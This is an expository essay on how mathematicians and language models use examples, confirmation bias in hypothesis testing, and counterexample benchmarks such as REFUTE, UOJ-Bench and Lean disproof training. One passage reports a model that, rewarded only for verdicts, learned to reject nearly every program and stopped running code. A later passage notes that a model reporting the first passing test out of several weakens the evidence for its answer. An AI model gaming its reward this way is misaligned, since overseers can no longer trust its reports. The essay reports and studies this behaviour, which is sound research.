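David went straight to algebra when he considered the conjecture that the product of two abundant numbers is abundant. A number n is abundant if its divisors add up to more than 2n. If n and m are both abundant, multiplying every divisor of n by every divisor of m gives products that add up to more than 4nm. This would prove the conjecture if the products were all different, but 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 both give 6, which counts only once as a divisor of nm. David noticed this problem after the interviewer questioned a step, and moved to the stronger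 claim that any multiple of an abundant number is abundant. This claim has a simpler proof, because multiplying each divisor of n by m gives distinct divisors of nm that add up to more than 2nm. Chris tried 12 × 18, found the conjecture plausible, and ran out of time before attempting a proof.

Examples would have helped David with the conjecture about multiples of a perfect number. Both students reached the list of divisors that add up to 2kn, and both first proposed k itself as the extra divisor. But k is k × 1, so it is already on the list. Chris sensed a difficulty, tried n = 6 and k = 2, and saw that 1 divides 12 but is not among 2, 4, 6 and 12. This led to a correct argument for every k above 1. For the case where k divides n, David proposed k², then k³ and so on, but these are on the list too. Alcock and Inglis credit both students with a general proof of the corrected claim, but David's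 argument as printed does not work. For example, when n = 6 and k = 5, the list is 5, 10, 15 and 30, which already includes David's extra divisor, 5.

David went on to complete a doctorate in algebraic topology, so not every successful mathematician relies heavily on examples. Heavy example use is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable reasoning, since Chris used many examples and still overlooked 20. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone has reasoned, which also matters when judging coding agents that rarely write tests. One small example at the step that was wrong would have helped David.

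Alcock and Inglis chose these two interviews from a set of eight to illustrate a contrast. They point out that if an approach happens to work on the first problem, it may influence how a person tackles the rest. Nobody knows whether Chris and David would have worked the same way on another day or in another branch of mathematics.

### Checking someone else's proof

Mathematicians also use examples to check individual steps in other people's proofs. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians read arguments in number theory, none of whom did research in that field. Together they judged 225 steps. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first but then found a reason to accept them. The reason came from general properties of the numbers or other objects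 in 48 cases and from examples alone in 19. The remaining ten fit neither group.

In seven of the 19 cases, the mathematician used a generic example. In four, they noticed a pattern in a systematic set of cases. In six, they looked for a counterexample and found none, and in two they tried a single case. In one of those two, the claim was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, for every even number a. The mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true because 3ᵃ is a power of 9 when a is even, and every power of 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, but the mathematician did not give this argument.

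The mathematicians who accepted a general claim after one case had better grounds for confidence before they checked than Balacheff's pupils, whose naive empiricism looks similar. Weber had told the mathematicians that these more advanced arguments were of the kind a mathematician might submit to a journal, and several said they trusted a colleague's odd-looking step more than a student's. When a step is already very likely to be right, even a weak check may leave little doubt. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have settled for high confidence, or may have seen how to turn their examples into a proof. He did not ask them how certain they were.

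Weber's breakdown covers only steps that the mathematicians accepted, so it doesn't show how often an example exposed an error. All eight did reject a proof that Weber had deliberately made faulty. Its conclusion, that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, is true, so testing the conclusion on examples would never have revealed the error. The error is in a step which asserts that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. Testing that step on 9 reveals the error, because the only prime factor of 9 is 3.

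Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a claim through examples. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians’ Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, asked 243 research mathematicians when they accept a theorem in their daily work. On average, they agreed strongly that they accept a theorem after checking its proof step by step, and moderately that they accept one after partial checks, such as finding that it holds for every example they know. A minority rejected every criterion except the step-by-step check. The measure of partial checking combined seven statements, so it doesn't show how much weight mathematicians give to examples alone.

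Mathematicians largely agree that examples alone don't amount to a proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study by Weber and Czocher in which nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments. Of these mathematicians, 62% judged a computer-assisted proof valid, 39% accepted a purely visual one, and none accepted the argument based only on examples.

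## Do models choose tests that could prove them wrong?

A person testing a hypothesis can use a case that fits it (a *compatible test*) or a case that it rules out (an *incompatible test*). Students who try a few easy cases are usually making compatible tests. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. Psychologists have studied it since 1960 with a number puzzle, and researchers now give versions of that puzzle to language models.

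### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other triples of numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said after each one whether it fitted the rule. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If it was wrong, he said so, and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

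The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but 2, 4, 6 suggests something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". Every triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a student who tested only triples that fit the narrower idea would always hear yes. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number is two more than the one before. After hearing that this was wrong, the student tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. The student announced two more rules about equal spacing before trying 1, 4, 9, which is not equally spaced, and finding the correct rule.

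Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one announced nothing. In the end, 21 found the rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of triples that were incompatible with the reasons the student had already given by the number that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong, 15 of whom had not tried a single incompatible triple. The six had also tried more triples before announcing, an average of 8 compared with fewer than 4, so patience may explain some of their success.

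An incompatible test does not always help. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks the rule "goes up by two", but it also breaks the true rule, so the answer is no, as the student expected. To learn that "goes up by two" is wrong, the student needs an incompatible triple that gets a yes, such as 2, 4, 7.

### When a compatible test can refute

Wason designed the task so that compatible tests would mislead people. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that such tests are not generally a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis, only compatible tests can refute the hypothesis. The table keeps the hypothesis "each number is two more than the last" and varies the true rule.

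| True rule | Compatible tests | Incompatible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Never refute: 6, 8, 10 gets yes, like every other | Can refute: 2, 4, 7 gets yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 gets no | Never refute: 2, 4, 7 gets no, like every other |
| Three even numbers | Can refute: 1, 3, 5 gets no | Can refute: 4, 6, 2 gets yes |

"Trying to prove yourself wrong" can therefore mean testing cases that you predict will not fit, or testing the cases most likely to show that your hypothesis is false. The two coincide in Wason's task but often differ elsewhere.

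Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis when the tester doesn't know how it relates to the truth. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible cases fit the true rule, and that the hypothesis also picks out 100, of which 60 are correct. The hypothesis then wrongly includes 40 cases and wrongly leaves out another 40. A compatible test chosen at random has 40 chances in 100 of exposing the error, while an incompatible test has only 40 in 900, or about 4%. In general, if the true rule and the hypothesis each cover a share p of all cases,

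P(refuted | compatible test) / P(refuted | incompatible test) = (1 − p) / p.

Compatible tests are better whenever p is below one half, as it is for most things people investigate, such as who has a particular disease. The calculation assumes that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule. This assumption fails in Wason's task, because the true rule (increasing numbers) fits about a sixth of all triples, while the hypothesis that the numbers go up by exactly two fits only a tiny fraction.

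A third way to test is to start from cases known to have the property and see whether the hypothesis covers them. For example, a tester could check the conjecture about multiples of six by going through a list of abundant numbers. Below 100, a random pick from that list refutes the conjecture 29% of the time, against about 7% for a random incompatible test and 6% for a random compatible one. A tester who simply prefers incompatible tests would miss this method.

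### Language models and hidden number rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a version of Wason's task. It tested three of them, all from the Qwen3 family, both with and without *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The paper counts each mode as a separate model, so it reports eleven models.

Each episode started from a triple that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 79, 43, 31 are all prime, never increase, are all positive, and include at least one prime. Four sets of four rules, with five starting triples for each set, gave 80 episodes. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule and proposed a triple, and the program answered whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. Unlike Wason's students, the models never learned whether a guess was right. An episode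 counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden rule, so a model could succeed without settling on the right answer.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias by having another model turn each guess into a short Python function that tested whether the next triple fitted it. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

With plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's upper figure of 78% comes from runs with special prompts. Every model proposed more compatible than incompatible triples. Across models and prompts, success was higher when the ratio of incompatible to compatible triples was higher, both with and without thinking mode. Some models gained nothing from testing. GPT-4o, for example, named the hidden rule in 11% of episodes, always on its first guess, before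 testing anything.

The ratios are not directly comparable with Wason's, because Wason averaged the ratios of individual students, while Jhaveri and colleagues pooled the tests from all episodes. A solved episode contributed only the tests before the first correct guess, and an unsolved one contributed all 45, so the pooled ratio mostly reflects unsolved episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ratio in the episodes it solved (0.85) than in those it did not (0.56). But in thinking mode with plain instructions, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had slightly lower ratios in the episodes they solved.

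Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, though some are narrow. Suppose the hidden rule is "all three numbers are prime" and the model guesses "at least one number is prime". The compatible triple 7, 8, 10 gets a no, which refutes the guess. An incompatible triple such as 4, 6, 8 also gets a no, but the guess predicts that answer. Wason's measure would still count the first test as a sign of bias and the second as a sign of open-mindedness.

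### Two prompts that encourage better tests

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people with Wason's task. *Think-in-Opposites* asks the model to pick one feature of the example, think of a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it still fits the rule. For example, a model that has seen 12, −36, −36 and guesses "the last two numbers are equal" could try 2, 4, 6. If the hidden rule is "all even", this triple fits, which shows that the last two numbers don't have to be equal.

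*Dual-Goal* asks the model for two rules at once, one describing the triples that fit the hidden rule (DAX) and one describing all the others (MED). The answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which this change greatly improved people's success, even though they tested fewer triples that they expected not to fit. Participants treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and looked for examples of each, so a triple that would have been an attempt to break one rule became an example of the other.

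The paper's abstract reports that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. These figures match the average for the six models in thinking mode, taken over both prompts. The results without thinking mode were mixed:

| Average success | Plain instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models in thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

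Average success across all eleven rose from 32% to 39%. Dual-Goal particularly harmed Qwen3-32B without thinking mode, which fell from 33% to 10% and got all its remaining successes from first guesses. The effect also varied by type of rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 6 successes in 15 episodes to 14 on rules about signs, such as "all negative", but fell from 13 to 8 on rules about odd and even numbers. These figures are rough because each group of 15 episodes covers only three rules.

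The prompts usually raised both the ratio and the success rate, which suggests that better-chosen tests were part of the reason models succeeded more often. But with Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. In a further experiment, models received a list of equally likely rules and had only four tests. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. With so few rules to choose between, there may have been little to gain from more incompatible tests.

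### More success with fewer incompatible tests

The three Qwen3 models, which played both with and without thinking mode, provide the clearest evidence that other abilities matter. With plain instructions, thinking mode made each of them more successful but less inclined to make incompatible tests.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
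|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B made about seven compatible tests for every incompatible one, yet it found more rules than when the ratio was two to one. Choosing tests that could disprove a guess is therefore only one cause of success. A model also has to interpret the answers, remember which ideas they rule out and think of a better rule. Written reasoning could help with all of these, though the experiment doesn't separate them. Prompts that encourage tests that could disprove a guess add to the benefit of thinking mode. For example, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 61% with Think-in-Opposites.

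### Guessing a category

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticize earlier work, including that of Jhaveri and colleagues, for not tracking how each guess relates to the true rule. In their own game, a model sees three items, such as "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", and has to discover the hidden category, in this case "animal". The starting items all come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so the first guess is usually too narrow, as in Wason's task. On each of up to 20 turns, the model either states a hypothesis and tests three more items, or guesses the category and learns whether the guess is right.

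Twelve models each played 100 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games, while the best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Extended reasoning did not guarantee success, since the small GPT-5-Nano used it and won only 12%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were compatible, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve, models with a larger share of compatible tests generally won fewer games.

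Bertolazzi and colleagues used another model to classify each hypothesis as narrower than the true category, broader, partly overlapping or completely separate. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns, and in those turns only an incompatible test could refute it. The classification also let them calculate the share of tests that did refute a hypothesis, which ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. This is a better measure than the share of incompatible tests because it also counts compatible tests that show a hypothesis is too broad.

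A model that refutes its guess still has to find a better one. GPT-OSS-120B refuted its hypotheses slightly more often than GPT-5.2-Chat (53% vs. 50%) but won fewer games (68% vs. 75%). In games they lost, models often turned to guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 23 of its 25 losses. These guesses may be as much a symptom of failure as a cause, since a lost game runs the full 20 turns and leaves more time for odd guesses.

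In each game, the same model also acted as the oracle through separate calls, and it sometimes gave wrong answers. Most models agreed with a human annotator on 85% to 95% of the answers checked. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of these errors on success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game.

### Which objects switch on the machine?

A task first designed for children uses physical causes instead of numbers and words. A machine switches on when the player places certain objects, called *blickets*, on it. Under an OR rule one blicket is enough, and under an AND rule all of them must be on the machine. The player tries combinations of objects to work out which are blickets and which rule applies.

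In an example from *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), A and B are the blickets among five objects and the rule is AND. Object A alone does nothing, B alone does nothing, and A and B together switch the machine on. If the rule can only be AND or OR, these three tests are enough to identify the rule and the blickets. Under an OR rule, at least one of A and B would have switched the machine on alone, so the rule must be AND. Both objects must be blickets because neither worked alone, and no other object can be one because A and B were enough. However, a player doesn't know in advance which pair to try.

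Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults and six models a version of the blicket task with four objects, two of them blickets. Among the 102 adults who chose their own tests, 48 of the 51 under the OR rule gave a fully correct answer, as did 34 of the 51 under the AND rule. GPT-5 was correct in all 24 OR trials and in 22 of 24 AND trials. The other models did worse with AND. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 18 OR trials but only 6 AND trials.

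Even successful players were not very efficient. Under the AND rule, people who succeeded used 11.2 tests on average and GPT-5 used 10.4. Each result can at best halve the 32 possible explanations, so the ideal would be about five perfectly chosen tests. Four objects allow only 16 combinations, including the empty one, so a player can succeed by trying most of them without being good at picking informative ones.

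The other adults, who did not both choose a test and see its result, did worse. One group watched another participant's tests and results. Under the AND rule, they identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the people who had chosen those tests, though both had seen the same evidence. Another group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them identified the right objects.

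Jhaveri and colleagues also used the blicket task, with four or eight objects and an additional rule under which the machine needs exactly one blicket. A compatible test here is a set of objects that the current guess predicts will switch the machine on. The Think-in-Opposites prompt raised average success by about nine percentage points in thinking mode and made almost no difference outside it. Without thinking mode, success and the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests moved in opposite directions for all three Qwen3 models. For example, the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.33, but the model's success fell from 64% to 56%.

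These models are all older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer benchmarks also use more complicated rules. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), before making decisions, agents construct their own tests to find hidden rules that combine several inputs, for example by taking a weighted sum or checking the inputs in order of priority.

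### From the number game to mathematics

A prompt has to be included each time, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make its effect permanent through training. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models chose with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, along with the reasoning that led to them, and trained the models to produce the same output from plain instructions. Success on new number rules rose from 41% to 64% for the 32B model and from 21% to 35% for the 8B model, though the evidence for the 8B model's improvement was weaker.

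The training carried over to the blicket task only for the larger model. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%, though the untrained model reached 86% with an adapted Think-in-Opposites prompt. Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance.

Training on the number game improved the 8B model's performance in mathematics but did not clearly improve the 32B model's. The models attempted problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition. After each wrong answer, they were told it was wrong and asked to try again, up to five times. The 8B model solved 33% of the problems before training and 60% after. On Beyond AIME, a second set of hard problems, it solved 30% before and 40% after. The 32B model's gains, from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, were not statistically significant. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room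 to improve.

Training on triples of numbers surprisingly helped with competition mathematics, perhaps because the 8B model learned to abandon a failed approach instead of repeating it. But Jhaveri and colleagues gave the mathematics test to models trained with Think-in-Opposites and not to models trained on ordinary transcripts of the number game, which would also provide practice in revising an answer over many turns. The gain therefore can't be credited to disconfirming tests in particular. The AIME result also comes from just 30 problems, of which the trained model solved 18 and the untrained one 10.

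With the retries, the models also received a reliable message that their answer was wrong, which ordinary self-checking does not provide. A model checking its own work must find an error before it can correct it, and it often keeps its first answer after reflecting. Wason's students had similar help. Of the 21 who found the rule, 15 did so only after the experimenter had rejected an earlier announcement. Wason noted that outside the laboratory "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and people can check them only against the evidence.

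## Can models find a counterexample when one exists?

A model can miss a counterexample because it never looks for one, or because it looks and cannot construct one. The number games barely test the ability to construct one, since writing down 2, 4, 7 takes no skill. Programming contests measure this ability better. Each contest problem specifies which inputs are allowed and what a correct program must print, so a computer can check whether a proposed input breaks a faulty program.

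### Breaking a short program

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, describe a program that got full marks from the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) even though it was wrong. The problem gives a set of constraints, each fixing the minimum or maximum of some stretch of a list, and asks for a list that satisfies them all. If the program finds no such list, it prints −1. The faulty program stores a lower bound for every position, starting at zero, and later decides whether a position has a minimum constraint with this line:

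`if (K_min[j] != 0)`

The programmer used 0 to mean "no constraint here", but 0 is also a permitted minimum. The counterexample requires a list of one number whose minimum is 0. The list containing just 0 is correct, but the program ignores the constraint and prints −1.

To find this input, a tester has to read the code closely enough to see that zero has two meanings, then choose a case where the confusion changes the output. The input also has to be allowed by the problem, because a program may do anything on inputs that the problem rules out. The tester also has to know that a correct list exists, since otherwise −1 would be the right answer. Finding a counterexample can be harder than solving the problem, because a solver can pick a method they understand and doesn't have to analyze someone else's code.

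Trying many random inputs doesn't always expose a fault. Another USACO program with full marks put identical items into groups and then ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. Arbiter, a model that Deng and colleagues trained to find such faults, ran 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then identified the loop in the code and built a test with all 200,000 items in one group. The loop would have needed 40 billion steps, so the program ran out of time.

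### The REFUTE benchmark

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to the contest site Codeforces. The problems were recent, and human experts had already found a counterexample to each program. The model had to write code that printed a legal input on which the faulty program gave a wrong answer, and Sinha and colleagues checked each attempt by running the code. Because every program was faulty, the benchmark measures the ability to construct a counterexample rather than the willingness to look for one.

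| Model | Problems it could probably solve | Programs broken | Broken when given a correct solution | Broken by random search with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% | not run |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% | not run |

The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-mini, could probably solve almost half of the problems but found counterexamples for fewer than a tenth of the incorrect programs. Letting it run code and see the results didn't help, as it still found them for only 8.6%. The gap is approximate because the estimates of solving ability come from the models' contest ratings rather than from attempts at these problems.

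Showing the models a correct solution made little difference. Of six models, two did slightly better with it, three did worse and o3-mini did the same. Lacking the right answer was therefore not the main obstacle. Even with a correct solution, a model still has to find an input on which the incorrect program gives a different output. The correct solution was more useful in a random search, which generates many inputs and compares the two programs' outputs. DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples for only 15.1% of the programs this way, though that was more than any model found by any other method.

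### Newer models and better-hidden errors

These scores are now out of date. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark, UOJ-Bench, built from a Chinese contest site, the Universal Online Judge. Users can try to break each other's accepted programs. If a user submits a legal input that makes one fail, the site adds the input to its tests and rejudges every program with a full score. The benchmark has an easy set of 479 programs that failed the standard tests and a hard set of 1,046 that passed them before another user found a counterexample. By Xu and colleagues' count, only 42 of the programs in REFUTE had errors that the standard tests missed.

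Every model that Xu and colleagues tested broke fewer than 60% of the easy programs and fewer than 50% of the hard ones in a single attempt. A few months later, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 broke 79% of the easy set and 77% of the hard set in one attempt, without running any code. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% and 67%. Deng and colleagues also collected 900 correct and incorrect programs from the 2026 USACO contests, and GPT-5.5 broke more than 90% of the incorrect ones.

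These figures and REFUTE's come from different programs, so comparing them measures progress only roughly. But the hard UOJ programs, unlike most of REFUTE's, had passed the standard tests, and Deng and colleagues did not tell the models whether a program was faulty. The low scores of early 2025 were largely due to the limitations of models at the time.

With enough attempts, even weaker models find most counterexamples. Xu and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B up to 20,000 attempts at each program in a sample from the hard set, and success rose above 90%. The same model found errors in more than 10% of 5,060 full-score programs that had no known counterexample, though Xu and colleagues had favored problems with a history of successful attacks. This approach depends on the site's judge, which can identify one success among thousands of failures because it has a correct solution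 and a program that checks whether inputs are legal. Without the judge, a model would have to recognize the successful attempt itself.

### Models that don't look

Deng and colleagues also recorded where attempts failed, which separates a model's willingness to reject a program from its ability to find an input that breaks it. A model could accept a program as correct, or reject it and offer an input meant to break it. The table gives results for the hard UOJ set, where every program was faulty.

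| Model | Offered a counterexample | Legal inputs that broke the program | All programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 90% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, able to run code | 60% | 86% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 37% | 31% |

Claude Opus 4.8's counterexamples worked about as often as GPT-5.5's, and it broke fewer programs mainly because it offered fewer counterexamples. Qwen3.5-397B offered one for nearly every program, but most didn't work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's usually worked, but it offered none for 40% of the programs. A prompt to look harder might therefore help DeepSeek-V4-Flash more than Qwen3.5-397B. The gain might be smaller than the table suggests, because models probably offer counterexamples for the programs whose errors are easiest to see.

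Training can make a model search less for counterexamples. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether a program was right or wrong. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by rejecting nearly all of them. It went from running code an average of 4.9 times per program to less than once, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed below 60%. To train another model, Arbiter, they gave most of the reward for a rejection only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Arbiter offered more counterexamples than the untrained model, and a larger share of them worked.

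A model may diagnose a program's error correctly and still fail to produce an input that exposes it. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. When a diagnosis was correct and came with a proposed counterexample, the counterexample broke the program 72% of the time.

### Proving a counterexample in Lean

In mathematics, anyone who proposes a counterexample must also prove that it is one. The CounterMath benchmark contains 1,216 such problems, stated in ordinary language and drawn from textbooks of counterexamples. But Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Disprove* that answers in ordinary language are hard to check rigorously, so they had models write their proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its logical rules.

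Training a model this way requires many false claims, and Li and colleagues made them by removing conditions from proven theorems. For example, it is a theorem that a positive whole number is abundant if it is a multiple of six and greater than 6. Without the condition "greater than 6", the claim is false, and 6 is a counterexample. In general, a theorem says that every x satisfying the conditions H₁ and H₂ also satisfies a conclusion C. After removing H₁, the task is to find an x for which

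H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false.

A theorem can stay true after a condition is removed. For example, "every multiple of 12 greater than 6 is abundant" stays true for positive numbers without "greater than 6". Li and colleagues first discarded conditions that the original proof never used, which removed some of these cases but not all. They produced 575,000 possible problems from about 322,000 theorems.

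An 8-billion-parameter model reasons in ordinary language and proposes a counterexample, and a 7-billion-parameter model tries to write a Lean proof that it works. Lean checks the proof, and both models train on the successful attempts, then repeat the process. On hard problems almost nothing succeeds, so the models would have little to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore added a smaller reward based on the removed condition. Any counterexample must violate that condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. In the abundant-number example, a counterexample can't be greater than 6. Proving that a proposed number violates the condition earns the smaller reward, even if the model can't prove the rest. With both rewards, the models solved about 49% of held-out problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% when only complete counterexamples counted.

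The trained pair also did better than existing systems on 1,058 problems translated from CounterMath into Lean, solving 222 at the first attempt while the best existing system solved 127. On two further sets of 3,000 problems, it solved 174 of those built from faulty translations and 213 of those built from faulty reasoning steps, compared with 111 and 144 for the best competitors. All three sets include some problems that contain mistakes, so the number solved is more informative than the percentage.

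Most of the improvement came from writing proofs rather than finding examples. Before training, the two models together solved 14.1% of the textbook problems at the first attempt. Training only the model that proposes examples raised this to 15.2%, while training only the one that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%. The score in Lean can therefore be low even when the proposed examples are good, because the proof-writing model may fail to prove that they work. That model also sometimes ignored the proposed example and used its own, so a solved problem doesn't always mean the proposed example was good.

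### Counterexamples to open conjectures

AI systems refuted several famous conjectures in 2026, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. But a list of successes doesn't show how often such searches fail. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, one per paper, and asked OpenAI models to prove or refute them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried first, then a stronger version of it tried the conjectures that were left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained.

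The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of each model then reviewed that model's answers, and 84% passed. No expert checked the answers, and a copy may repeat the original's mistakes, so these numbers don't measure how many problems the models solved.

The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as standard examples that a specialist would try early on. Some conjectures failed for a graph with a single vertex or for the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who wrote them may have meant to exclude such cases, just as someone who says that multiples of six are abundant may only have forgotten about 6. Such a counterexample refutes the conjecture as written but may not refute the intended claim. The last round produced only six counterexamples, and the reviewer judged that five of them involved a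 less obvious choice.

### Why a checked counterexample deserves trust

Once a reliable procedure has checked a counterexample, it doesn't matter who found it, how they found it, or how many attempts they discarded. An input that breaks a program shows that the program is wrong, whether it came from a weak model or an expert. A correct program has no counterexamples, so this holds even if the model failed 19,999 times first. By contrast, a model that reports the first pass out of several tests weakens the evidence for its answer.

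A counterexample that passes a check can be trusted only if the check itself is correct. For a program, the rules for legal inputs and the reference solution must both be right. For a Lean proof, the formal statement must express what its writer meant. An early draft by Li and colleagues contained an incorrect formal statement in an example about sequences of whole numbers. The theorem concluded that the fourteenth term is not 523, so a counterexample needed a fourteenth term equal to 523. The draft instead required a fourteenth term other than 523, and presented a sequence whose fourteenth term is 0 as a correct answer. Lean could have accepted a proof about that sequence, since it checks only the statement it receives. A reader, Terry Ding, pointed out the mistake.

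### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for a counterexample is evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose a searcher finds counterexamples to a share h of wrong answers, and a reliable judge checks each counterexample. Right answers always survive the search and wrong ones survive with probability 1 − h, so a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − h) in favor of the answer being right.

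If 70% of answers are right to begin with and o3-mini finds counterexamples to wrong ones at its REFUTE rate of 9%, an answer it fails to refute has only a 72% chance of being right. With GPT-5.5, at its rate of 77% on the hard UOJ set, that chance is 91%.

The right value of h depends on which errors are likely to be present. A searcher that finds most simple slips may miss most of the errors that survive a standard set of tests. Repeating the search also helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because an error missed once is more likely to be missed again. The system trained by Li and colleagues solved 21% of the textbook problems at the first attempt. Nine independent attempts at that rate would solve 88%, but the system's nine attempts solved only 29%. Those attempts used three examples with three proofs each, and some of the problems have no solution as stated. A stronger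 searcher can succeed where a weaker one failed. GPT-5.6 Sol left 118 of the 200 open conjectures unresolved, and in the later rounds the models proposed counterexamples to 21 of them.

A model's verdict that a program is correct can be stronger evidence than a failed search for a counterexample alone, because the model's reasoning may also have established why the program works. On the harder USACO problems, a third of the programs were correct, compared with 91% of those GPT-5.5 accepted and 63% of those DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance was therefore about 21 for GPT-5.5 and 3.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

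GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the correct programs. Counting only rejections that came with a checked counterexample would have removed all of these false alarms, because a correct program cannot fail on a legal input. It would also have let through about 8% of the faulty programs instead of 4%, because GPT-5.5 rejected some faulty programs without being able to find a working counterexample.

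## What happens when a model also supplies the expected result?

A programming contest has a correct solution on file, so a computer can check whether an input really breaks a program. A model that tests its own program usually has no correct solution to check against. It can generate hundreds of inputs, but each one needs an expected result, and if that result is wrong, the test is misleading. Testers call this the *oracle problem*, where the oracle is whatever supplies the expected result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, sorted GPT-4's wrong tests for a set of Python tasks by type of error. When the model had worked from the task description alone, the expected result was wrong in 99% of these tests and the input in fewer than 1%.

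Older test generators, such as EvoSuite for Java, avoid the problem by running the program and recording whatever it returns as the expected result. These tests cannot show that the current version computes a wrong result. A language model might do better because it can also read the task description, the comments and the names in the code, which indicate what the program should do.

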